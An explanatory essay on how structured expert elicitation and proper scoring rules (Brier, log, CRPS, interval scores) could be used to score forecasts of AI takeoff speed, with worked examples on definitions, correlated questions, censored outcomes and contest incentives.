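# Scoring Forecasts of AI Takeoff Speed: What Structured Expert Elicitation Can and Cannot Settle

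## What takeoff speed means and how expert judgment is elicited

AI takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability in research to far beyond it. Companies already use AI systems to help build better AI systems. If those systems come to do most of the work, each improvement may bring the next one sooner, and researchers disagree about how much sooner. Some expect years of visible acceleration, which would give governments and markets time to notice, while others expect only months. Still others reject the idea of a takeoff and see AI as one more technology that will have effects only as fast as companies and institutions reorganise around it.

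People often state the disagreement in probabilities. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, discuss a "software-only singularity", in which a company's stock of chips and data stays about the same but its AI keeps finding better ways to use them. Each better AI finds the next improvement faster, until about ten years of progress fits into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and puts Kokotajlo's figure above 50%. Sceptics often argue from what they see at work. The first reader comment in Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) is from someone who uses AI at work every day and reports seeing nothing of the kind.

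Forecasters face few consequences if numbers like these turn out wrong. Structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for getting probabilities from experts, lets forecasts be scored against what happens. But everyone must understand the quantity being forecast in the same way, and "takeoff speed" does not yet have a shared definition. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, found that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement about when AI will match people at most economically valuable work. They also found that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

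Their subject was timelines, which are dates, whereas takeoff speed is a duration or a rate. A date does not determine a speed. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is consistent with a fast transition once it begins. The word "timeline" is itself ambiguous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six different events people may mean by it, including the end of human involvement in AI research and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

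### Four kinds of number

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* classified takeoffs by duration, with minutes to days counting as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. But AI Impacts, a research group, points out that the criteria for saying a takeoff has occurred are usually ambiguous, which makes its duration hard to measure. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test based on economic growth instead. Under his test, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles, and fast if it doesn't. Either kind would require growth far above today's rate of roughly 3% a year, since doubling in four years takes about 19% a year. AI Impacts looked for the fast pattern in history at any scale (a doubling in *n* years with no earlier doubling in 4*n* years) and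 found it only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC.

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build, so it will come first and will already transform the economy. Christiano's *Arguments about fast takeoff* accordingly places most of the disagreement in the period before anyone has powerful AI. A slow takeoff could still begin soon. In a November 2026 interview, published as Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said that if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

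World output can be a poor guide to progress in AI, though. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a world in which AI improves gradually but adds little to the economy until it is almost able to take it over, so growth rises abruptly. A reply under the post responds with a calculation. Suppose AI can replace human workers one for one, human output stays near 1 unit, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which raises the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was barely above 1. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the four-year doubling is therefore complete before the one-year doubling starts, and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead multiplies by ten each year, the one-year doubling begins when AI output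 is only an eighth of human output. No four-year doubling comes before it, so the takeoff counts as fast.

Other forecasters define takeoff speed by the time between two capability milestones, such as human-level AI and AI far more capable than any human, rather than by economic effects. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a computer simulation of AI progress, gives unusually exact definitions for five milestones.

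| Milestone | Ability | Defining test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Does all the coding at a leading AI project | With these AIs and no human coders, a present-day project would go as fast as with human coders and no AIs. The AIs may use 5% of the project's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Does all the research as well | Meets the AC test, and is as good at choosing and interpreting experiments as a human staff who all match the project's best researcher. It may use 1% of the computing power for this |
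| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | Far exceeds the best human researcher | Its lead over the project's top researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the present-day US |
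| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional |

Nobody can run these tests as written, because that would require putting a future AI into the world of 2025. Later versions are closer to a decision a company might face. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an AC as existing when the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes SAR as roughly the point where a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

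Estimates of takeoff speed depend heavily on the choice of endpoints. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that going from AC to ASI would take less than a year, and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. SAR to TED-AI is a shorter stretch within that range. By November 2026, the group expected SAR to arrive in 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI would arrive before 2028, so in many of the futures it considers, the gap between the two is only months.

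Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, uses an earlier starting point. It defines takeoff speed as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate 100%, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the switch and could make it within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough chips to run all the copies of the AI. Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. AI could reach 5% through a single success such as automated driving, and at 50% the transformation might already be under way. Davidson also considered measuring takeoff by economic growth, which is much easier to observe than the share of automatable tasks but can lag far behind what AI is able to do.

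To estimate the interval, Davidson needed a unit of distance, and used effective compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training an AI system. Better algorithms reach the same ability with fewer operations, so effective compute combines the two: it is the training compute that older methods would have needed. If one operation with 2025 algorithms does the work of ten with 2020 algorithms, the same chips supply ten times the effective compute. As a formula,

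effective compute = quality of algorithms × operations per dollar × dollars spent on training.

Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI able to do 20% of them, though anything from ten times to a hundred million times seemed plausible. Human investment alone would raise effective compute a little more than threefold a year, reaching a 10,000-fold increase in about eight years. In a fuller simulation, where AI also speeds up research and economic growth, this took about five years. When Davidson let the uncertain inputs vary, the median was 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. The research figure is longer because research may be easier to automate. AI may already have taken over most research tasks by the time it can do a fifth of the tasks in the general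 economy, so the period measured for research starts earlier.

The pace multiplier is the current rate of AI progress divided by its rate in a stated earlier period. It measures speed at one moment, so forecasters can estimate it long before a takeoff is over, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did for one company. The number can be interpreted only with its baseline. For example, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, report a "pace of progress" of about 0.65, where 1 is the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). Progress was slower than in the scenario but had not dropped to 65% of its historical rate.

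Forecasters also have to specify what is speeding up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much AI must speed up researchers' labour to double overall progress. Growth in effective compute comes partly from more compute and partly from better algorithms. If each supplies half, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. If algorithms supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Better algorithms depend on compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra uses a simple formula in which the two matter equally, so the speed-up in algorithms is the square root of the speed-up in labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes a speed-up of two to three times in algorithms, which requires labour to speed up four to nine times. The same company on the same day could therefore report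 a multiplier of 2, 3 or 9, depending on whether it meant capabilities, algorithms or labour.

### One history, several speeds

Suppose that in year 0 AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. Progress stays steady, and in year 4 the best AI gains 11 points on a capability index, up from its earlier rate of 10 a year. In year 7 a company builds a SAR. The index then climbs at a rate of 60 points a year for six months, after which the company has a TED-AI. By year 8 there are enough chips to run it everywhere, but firms, courts and hospitals adopt it slowly. World output doubles between years 10 and 14, and it first doubles within a single year in year 16.

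This takeoff is slow on both Christiano's test and Davidson's measure. The step from 20% to 100% of tasks takes eight years, and Davidson's simulation gave about an 80% chance of something quicker. The step from SAR to TED-AI is fast, taking six months. The pace multiplier is 1.1 in year 4 and 6 in year 7, so whether it indicates a fast takeoff depends on the year it is measured. If the engineering stayed the same but firms held back until year 12 and then all adopted AI at once, output would double in a year with no four-year doubling before it. The takeoff would then count as fast on Christiano's test, though the other measures would not change.

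If one expert had predicted a slow takeoff in world output and another had predicted a fast one from SAR to TED-AI, both would have been right in the original history. No score could rank one above the other, because their predictions did not conflict.

### The steps of an elicitation

Organisers begin by looking for experts who know the subject but think about it in different ways. For takeoff, that means at least AI researchers, economists who study growth, and some sceptics.

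They then write the questions, each with resolution criteria that specify what observation settles the question and when. "Will AI progress speed up sharply in 2027?" has no such criteria. A usable question might be how much the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public index of AI ability, will rise between 1 January and 31 December 2027. The criteria would specify the version of the index, the day it is read, and how to resolve the question if the publisher revises the scale or stops publishing the index.

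The experts then train on questions with known answers, find out how often and by how much they were wrong, and adjust. After that, each expert answers the real questions alone, usually giving a low, a middle and a high value, or a probability for a yes-or-no question. They answer alone so that a senior or very confident colleague cannot influence the others before they have thought for themselves.

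The experts talk only after giving their first estimates in private. The organisers show them the spread of answers, often without names, and ask for reasons. One expert may have misread the question, and another may know about a new data centre that the rest overlooked. The discussion is meant to bring out such differences, and the experts don't have to agree. Each expert then gives a second estimate, again in private.

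The organisers combine the second estimates by a rule fixed beforehand. Suppose five experts put the chance that the index rises by more than 20 points at 10%, 20%, 30%, 60% and 80%. The average is 40% and the median is 30%, so an organiser who picked the rule after seeing the estimates could choose between those results. Some rules give more weight to experts who did well on test questions. When the year is over, the organisers check the index and score every forecast, including the combined one, with a formula under which experts do best by reporting what they believe.

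### Calibration, informativeness and superforecasters

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives ten ranges and is 90% sure of each, about nine should contain the true answer. If the questions are independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will capture exactly nine answers 39% of the time, all ten 35% of the time and eight 19% of the time. Eight is therefore weak evidence of poor calibration. Six or fewer would happen by luck only about once in eighty attempts, so a forecaster who gets six probably gave ranges that were too narrow.

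Takeoff happens at most once, and nobody can check a forecaster's calibration on a single event. Organisers therefore have to judge forecasters on many smaller questions that resolve sooner. Few such questions are available so far, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

A useful forecast also needs informativeness, the degree to which it narrows down what will happen, as well as good calibration. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Forecasters who give ranges can likewise achieve good calibration by making them very wide. Davidson's simulation put 80% of its probability between 0.8 and 12.5 years for the general economy. That range may well honestly reflect how little anyone knew in 2023, but it includes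 both a ten-month takeoff and a twelve-year one, so the outcome could easily fall inside it whichever camp was right.

Some elicitations include superforecasters as well as subject experts. Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year the project grouped the most accurate 2% or so of its forecasters into teams. Superforecasters have a track record of scored forecasts, and few AI researchers have one of any length. The original superforecasters earned theirs mainly on questions about politics and economics that were resolved within about a year.

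## How a scoring rule separates two forecasters

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, so that organisers can compare forecasters once a question has resolved. Suppose one person puts the chance that AI progress will accelerate sharply by a set date at 20%, and another puts it at 8%. These are the medians that METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI systems, got from experts and superforecasters, respectively, for a threefold acceleration before 2029. Both forecasts allow for either outcome, so neither can be proved wrong, but a score can measure how much better one of them fitted what happened. Over many questions, the differences in score add up to evidence about whose probabilities to trust.

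### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome. The logarithmic score, or log score, uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Write *p* for the stated probability, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then

Brier penalty = (*p* − *y*)²

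log penalty = −ln *p* if the event happens, and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not.

Both are penalties, so lower is better. The log penalty is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| Rule and outcome | 20% forecaster | 8% forecaster | Who does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, it happens | 0.64 | 0.85 | 20%, by 0.21 |
| Brier, it does not | 0.04 | 0.01 | 8%, by 0.03 |
| Log, it happens | 1.61 | 2.53 | 20%, by 0.92 |
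| Log, it does not | 0.22 | 0.08 | 8%, by 0.14 |

The forecaster who gave the acceleration a 20% chance gains a lot if it happens and loses a little if it doesn't. Both forecasters thought it unlikely, so its absence is only weak evidence for either of them.

These rules are useful only if people report what they believe. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a rule strictly proper if forecasters expect their best score from stating their true belief, and a worse one from stating anything else. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Someone who believes *q* but reports *p* expects a penalty of

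*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

For the log score, the extra penalty that someone expects from reporting *p* instead of *q* is

*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

Since ln *x* is never more than *x* − 1, −*D* is at most (*p* − *q*) + (*q* − *p*) = 0. So *D* is never negative, and it is zero only when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call *D* the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence.

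A linear penalty, the distance between *p* and *y*, fails this test. Its expected value is *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*p*. If *q* is below one half, this rises with *p*, so a report of 0% minimizes the expected penalty. Someone who believes the probability is 20% expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 20% and 0.20 for reporting 0%. The 8% forecaster would also report 0%, so the record would not show that the two disagree.

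Organisers still have to choose among the proper rules, because different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). In the example, if events of this kind happen 13.5% of the time, the Brier score favours the 8% forecaster in the long run, because 8% is nearer to 13.5% than 20% is. The log score favours the 20% forecaster, because it penalises errors near zero more heavily.

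The choice of scoring rule matters for takeoff because some sceptics give it very low probabilities. If the event happens, a forecaster who said 1% gets a Brier penalty of 0.98 and one who said 0.1% gets 1.00, so the Brier score hardly separates them. Their log penalties differ more, at 4.6 and 6.9. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues recommend log scoring for rare catastrophes for this reason in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. But under log scoring, a forecaster who says 0% gets an infinite penalty if the event happens, so the researchers counted every 0% as 1%. Organisers who do the same should announce the floor beforehand, because it sets the largest penalty a confident sceptic can get.

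The two rules can also rank forecasters differently when a question has more than two answers. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, imagines a football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster gave 55% to a win, 45% to a draw and 0% to a loss, while another gave 50%, 30% and 20%. The Brier score puts the second forecaster ahead, despite the lower probability for a win, because the first put so much on a draw. The log score puts the first ahead because it ignores how a forecaster divided the rest among the other outcomes.

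### Ranges and full distributions

For forecasts of a quantity, such as a number of months, the quantile score, also called the pinball score, applies to a single percentile. If *r* is the value given for level *α* (0.9 for the 90th percentile) and *x* is the outcome, the penalty is

*α*(*x* − *r*) if *x* is above *r*, and (1 − *α*)(*r* − *x*) if *x* is below *r*.

A small increase in *r* reduces the penalty by *α* per unit if the outcome lands above *r* and increases it by 1 − *α* per unit if the outcome lands below. The expected reduction and increase balance when the forecaster assigns probability *α* to the outcome landing below *r*, so reporting honestly again minimizes the expected penalty.

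Suppose the same two people forecast how long AI developers will take to reach a set score on a new benchmark. The 20% forecaster expects fast progress and gives an average wait of one year, while the 8% forecaster gives four years. Both use an exponential distribution, so the chance that the wait lasts longer than *t* years is e^(−*t*) for the 20% forecaster and e^(−*t*/4) for the 8% forecaster. Their 90th percentiles are 2.3 and 9.2 years. If the wait turns out to be four years, the 20% forecaster's penalty is 0.9 × 1.7 = 1.53 and the 8% forecaster's is 0.1 × 5.2 = 0.52.

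For a range, Gneiting and Raftery recommend the interval score, a penalty that combines two quantile scores. The penalty for an 80% range is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Davidson's range of 0.8 to 12.5 years therefore receives a penalty of at least 11.7, while a rival range of half a year to two years receives 1.5 if the outcome falls inside it. Davidson's range receives the smaller penalty only if takeoff lasts longer than about three years.

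Ranges can also score badly even when they are narrow on average and contain the right share of outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery compared three ways of making 95% ranges for a simulated series, with 100,000 ranges each. All three contained close to 95% of the outcomes. The method with the narrowest ranges, 3.79 units wide on average, received a penalty of 10.64, while another with an average width of 4.00 received 9.55. The narrowest method shrank its ranges to a point exactly when the series was most uncertain. Checking coverage alone, which is roughly what Cooke's calibration score does, would not have revealed this.

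If forecasters give a full distribution, organisers can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*t*) − 1{*x* ≤ *t*})² d*t*.

Here *F*(*t*) is the stated probability that the outcome is *t* or less, and 1{*x* ≤ *t*} is 1 if the outcome is *t* or less and 0 otherwise. The CRPS adds up the Brier penalties for the yes-or-no question "Will it have happened by *t*?" over every date *t*. It is proper because each Brier penalty is. In the benchmark example, if the wait is four years, the 20% forecaster's CRPS is 2.54 years and the 8% forecaster's is 0.94 years. If a forecaster names a single date with certainty, the CRPS is the size of the error. The CRPS also rewards probability placed close to the outcome, unlike the log score, which for a full distribution uses only the probability density at the exact outcome.

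### From scores to odds

The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If the acceleration happens, the 20% forecaster gave it 20/8 = 2.5 times the probability that the 8% forecaster did, and their scores differ by ln 2.5, or 0.92. If it doesn't happen, the 8% forecaster gave that result 92/80 = 1.15 times as much probability, and the scores differ by ln 1.15, or 0.14. This ratio is a Bayes factor, the number by which an observer should multiply the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the evidence. The statistician I. J. Good called its logarithm the weight of evidence. One question settles very little, because an observer who starts with no preference between the forecasters ends at 2.5 to 1 for the 20% forecaster or 1.15 to 1 for the 8% forecaster.

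More questions help because the probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains. Suppose the two people give 20% and 8% on every question in a long series, and 20% is the true frequency. On each question the 20% forecaster can expect to gain

0.2 × 0.92 − 0.8 × 0.14 ≈ 0.07 nats.

If 20% is the true frequency, the 20% forecaster's expected gain over the 8% forecaster is about 0.071 nats per question, which is the relative entropy *D* from the proof above with *q* = 20% and *p* = 8%. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats, so reaching them takes about 42 questions. If 8% is the true frequency, the expected gain is 0.055 nats per question in the 8% forecaster's favour, and reaching the same odds takes about 54 questions.

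These are averages, and luck can change the result. Of 42 questions with a true frequency of 20%, eight or nine should come true. Nine gives odds of 38 to 1 in favor of the 20% forecaster, but eight gives only 13 to 1. That forecaster has a 47% chance of reaching 20 to 1 and a 13% chance of being behind. A 95% chance of being ahead requires roughly 90 questions.

In real contests the leading forecasters are usually much closer together than 20% and 8%, so it takes more questions to separate them. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) simulated longer versions of an actual football forecasting contest. Even if the winner's probabilities had been exactly right, the winner would have needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of coming first. The forecaster in third place would have needed about 1,024. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) also found in simulations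 that 100 questions are too few to reveal differences in accuracy.

The forecasters must also answer the same questions. Someone who forecasts only near-certainties will get low penalties without skill. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) suggests making everyone answer every question, or assuming that people who skip a question agree with the group's median.

### One takeoff and many related questions

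Forty-two questions about AI progress are unlikely to be independent. Whether benchmark scores jump, revenues soar and companies stop hiring programmers may all depend on whether AI has begun to speed up AI research. In the extreme case, all 42 questions always resolve the same way. If they all resolve as no, adding up the scores as if the questions were independent gives the 8% forecaster a lead of 42 × 0.14 = 5.9 nats, or about 350 to 1. The correct odds are still 1.15 to 1, because the 42 answers amount to a single observation.

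Weaker correlations between questions also make the average score much noisier. If every pair of questions has a correlation of 0.1, the average score over any number of them is at least as noisy as an average over ten independent questions. Organisers can reduce this noise by looking for questions whose outcomes have different causes.

They can also let forecasters update between questions. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by the statistician Philip Dawid that formalizes this. The probability of a series of outcomes equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If the 42 questions resolve one after another, both forecasters revise their answers after the first. Once they see that the questions move together, they give nearly the same answers to the rest, so the later questions add almost nothing to the gap between their scores.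 Adding up the log scores from these updated forecasts gives the right odds even when the questions are related. However, forecasters have to keep answering, so this method doesn't work for long-range forecasts made once at the start unless forecasters also say how they would update.

The takeoff itself provides at most one outcome. If Erdil gives a software-only singularity a 15% chance and Kokotajlo gives it 50%, the low end of his range, the event would favour Kokotajlo by 3.3 to 1, and its absence would favour Erdil by 1.7 to 1. To get 20-to-1 odds from a single event, two people would need probabilities as far apart as 60% and 3%, and the event would have to happen.

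A single outcome can also reverse a ranking. Tetlock and colleagues studied 1997 forecasts of nuclear war. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had given lower probabilities than other participants, and since no war came, their log penalty was lower, at 0.09 against 0.21. The researchers calculated that if a nuclear war had occurred before 2007, the specialists' penalty would have been 3.21 and the others' 2.63. Because history can't be rerun, nobody can tell whether the specialists judged the risk better or were lucky, and the same will be true of anyone who turns out to be right about takeoff.

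### Outcomes that arrive late

A question with a deadline can resolve as yes at any time before the deadline, but as no only after it has passed, so early scoring favours forecasters who give higher probabilities. If 8 of 100 independent three-year questions will come true, about four will have done so halfway through. If organisers score only those four, the forecaster who gave each question 20% leads the one who gave each 8% by 3.7 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 39 to 1. At the deadline, with all 100 questions scored, the 8% forecaster leads by 5.5 nats, or about 250 to 1.

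*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) gives the general rule that a proper score stops being proper if evaluators choose cases by their outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes this error in sets of already resolved questions that researchers use to test AI forecasters. One set asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, a question that could have resolved already only if the answer was yes.

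Durations have the same problem. Statisticians call a duration censored if observation stops before the duration ends. Suppose that, of the two benchmark forecasts with averages of one and four years, the four-year forecast is correct. After two years, developers have reached the target score on 39% of a large set of benchmarks, and those took 11 months on average. Anyone who looks only at these finished cases will conclude that the one-year forecast was excellent. Its average log penalty on them is 0.92, against 1.62 for the four-year forecast.

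Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, solve this by cutting off the forecast at the same point as the observation. If observation stops at time *c*, the log penalty becomes

−ln *f*(*x*) if the duration ended at *x*, and −ln(1 − *F*(*c*)) if it was still running at *c*,

where *f* is the forecaster's probability density. An unfinished case is thus scored by the probability that the forecaster gave to its lasting at least that long. For a benchmark still unbeaten after two years, the one-year forecast costs 2 nats and the four-year forecast 0.5. Over all the cases, finished and unfinished, the averages are 1.57 and 0.94, so the correct forecast is ahead.

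The CRPS similarly needs to add up the Brier penalties only as far as *c*. If the wait is still unfinished after two years, the one-year forecast then gets a penalty of 0.76 years and the four-year forecast a penalty of 0.12 years. People who predicted a short takeoff would therefore start to score worse well before a long one was over. Dates after *c* remain unscored, so two people who agree about the first two years and disagree about the next ten get the same score for now.

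This assumes that the reason observation stopped is unrelated to how much longer the duration would have lasted, beyond what observers already know. A company might break that assumption if it stopped publishing results because its progress had become very fast. Many of the unfinished cases would then have been about to end, and the score would favour people who had predicted slow progress. Jonkers and colleagues also warn against filling in missing outcomes from the forecaster's own distribution. In their experiments, scores built that way sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true one.

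### Prizes and bets

A proper score encourages honesty only if forecasters care about the score itself. Many contests reward the top places instead, which changes the best strategy. Suppose the 20% and 8% forecasters compete for one prize on one question. If both report honestly, the 20% forecaster wins only if the acceleration happens, and so expects a 20% chance of winning. By reporting 5% instead, that forecaster wins if it doesn't happen, and so expects an 80% chance. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a matching example with beliefs of 80% and 90%. It also quotes the winner of a 2017 contest on college basketball, who modelled both the games and what the other entrants would submit.

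Gambling is even more attractive when the outcomes of several questions share a cause. A contestant who thinks a sharp acceleration has a 20% chance of happening could answer every related question as if the acceleration were certain. They will usually score terribly, but they have close to a 20% chance of first place, far better than an honest forecaster can expect among 200 entrants. Paleka and colleagues describe the same strategy for questions that depend on who wins a presidential election. After an AI boom, the top of a leaderboard could therefore be full of people who had answered as if the boom were certain.

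Organisers can avoid this by paying in proportion to the score, without a bonus for passing a threshold or finishing first. If there must be a single prize, Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery in which a better score gives a better chance of winning. With two contestants, each might get a 50% chance plus or minus half the gap in their Brier scores. The 20% forecaster would then win 60% of the time if the acceleration happened and 48% of the time if it didn't. Because the chance of winning rises linearly with a proper score, exaggerating no longer improves a forecaster's expected chance of winning. For many independent questions, they run one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most, so the best forecaster is nearly certain to get it.

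Bets reveal less about people's probabilities than a scoring rule does, though they seem simpler. The two forecasters could trade a contract that pays $1 if the acceleration happens, at a price of 14 cents. The 20% forecaster would buy and the 8% forecaster would sell, each expecting to make 6 cents. Someone who believed 90% would also buy, so the trade shows only whether a person's probability is above or below 14%. The amount people stake depends on their wealth and willingness to take risks as well as their beliefs. A takeoff could also change the value of money before the contract pays out.

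One way of betting does reproduce the log score. A Kelly bettor stakes the share of their money that maximizes its expected logarithm. If the 8% forecaster offers fair odds of 11.5 to 1 against the acceleration, the 20% forecaster should stake 13% of their money. Their total will then multiply by 2.5 if the acceleration happens and by 0.87 if it doesn't, which are the Bayes factors from before. MacKay warns that this is risky in practice, because growth falls quickly for people who overestimate their advantage, and many bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

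Tetlock and colleagues propose betting reputations instead of money. Rival schools design a study together, and each states beforehand how likely it thinks each result is and how much that result would change its mind. In their example, sceptics of long-range forecasting give a 10% chance that expertise will improve forecasts by more than a certain amount, while their opponents give 50%. An improvement that large would favour the opponents by 5 to 1, and any other result would favour the sceptics by 1.8 to 1.

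## When experts with different causal models can be scored on the same quantity

Rival schools can be scored on the same result only if both are willing to put a probability on it. This is hard for takeoff speed, because people who disagree about it usually start from different views of what drives AI progress. One expert may think that AI can keep finding better algorithms with the chips a company already has, while another may think that new algorithms require experiments, which need chips that take years to make. A question written in the terms of one causal model may not make sense to an expert who holds the other.

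### Asking about observables

In the late 1980s, the US nuclear regulator wanted to know what would happen inside a reactor's containment building after the reactor vessel failed, but experts disagreed sharply about the physics. *Uncertainty analysis comes to integrated assessment models for climate change…and conversely* (Cooke 2012) describes how the organisers handled this disagreement. They asked only about the results of possible observations, because they could not ask experts how uncertain they were about a parameter of a model those experts rejected.

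Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, give two "golden rules" for writing questions. The first is to ask about quantities that somebody could observe, at least in principle. Many of the guide's questions describe experiments that are physically possible but too slow, expensive or dangerous to carry out. The second is to phrase the question in the terms experts already think in. The first rule is now common advice. Of the guidelines that *Review of SEE guidelines* compares, five recommend asking for observable quantities and two more do so in practice.

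Some causal models of takeoff include a constant for how much algorithms improve each time research effort doubles. If it is high enough, each advance speeds up the next, even without new chips. An expert who thinks chips are the limit will deny that such a constant exists, but can still forecast how much computing power it will take in December 2028 to train an AI that matches the best benchmark score of December 2026. Anyone with enough money could measure that, whatever they believe about its causes.

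The question must also specify what forecasters should assume and what they should treat as uncertain. In an example from the guide, experts forecast how a radioactive plume will spread when cloud covers five eighths of the sky. An expert objects that high and low clouds have very different effects. The organiser replies that the height is unspecified, so the expert's range should allow for both. A takeoff question might likewise specify that forecasters should assume chip exports stay legal, or that they should judge how likely a ban is. If it does neither, two experts may give different numbers only because they made different assumptions.

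The decision analyst Ron Howard proposed the clarity test, or clairvoyant test, to check whether a question is clear enough. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past, present and future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will AI do most AI research by 2028?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask whether "most" refers to hours, tasks or discoveries.

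Cooke considers Howard's clairvoyant test too strict for some useful models and suggests a looser one, following the physicist Percy Bridgman. It requires anyone who uses a term to say how they would measure it if they had the means and permission. The AI Futures Project's original test for an Automated Coder involves putting future AIs into a 2025 company. It arguably meets Bridgman's standard but not Howard's, because the experiment will never happen and the clairvoyant would have no result to report. To score a forecast, somebody must also make the measurement and publish it.

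### From forecasts of observables back to parameters

People who build takeoff models still need values for the parameters. Probabilistic inversion lets them infer these from experts' forecasts of observables, without asking the experts about the parameters. They search for a distribution over the parameters that reproduces those forecasts when run through the model.

A simple model shows the idea. Suppose each doubling in the quality of algorithms takes *q* times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if *q* is below 1 and slows down if it is above 1. If the first doubling takes *d* months, the times to two and four doublings are

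*T*₂ = *d*(1 + *q*) and *T*₄ = *d*(1 + *q* + *q*² + *q*³).

The third and fourth doublings together take *q*² times as long as the first and second, so

*q* = √((*T*₄ − *T*₂)/*T*₂).

Two experts both expect two doublings to take 16 months. One expects four doublings to take 25 months, which implies *q* = 0.75. The other expects 41 months, which implies *q* = 1.25. Neither had to think about *q* or believe that it exists, which matters because they may reject some of the model's consequences. For example, if *q* stayed at 0.75 forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 37 months, but the first expert forecast only four doublings and doesn't have to accept that conclusion.

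Real experts give ranges, so the calculation has to use whole distributions. A computer draws thousands of pairs of *d* and *q*, gives them equal weight, and calculates *T*₂ and *T*₄ for each. It then adjusts the weights until 5% of the total weight lies below the expert's 5th percentile for *T*₂, half lies below the median, and so on. Doing the same for *T*₄ disturbs the fit to *T*₂, so the computer alternates between them until both fit. In the online supplement to the 2012 paper, Cooke works through an example from climate economics with five percentiles for each of three quantities, in which the computer ran through all fifteen constraints 100 times.

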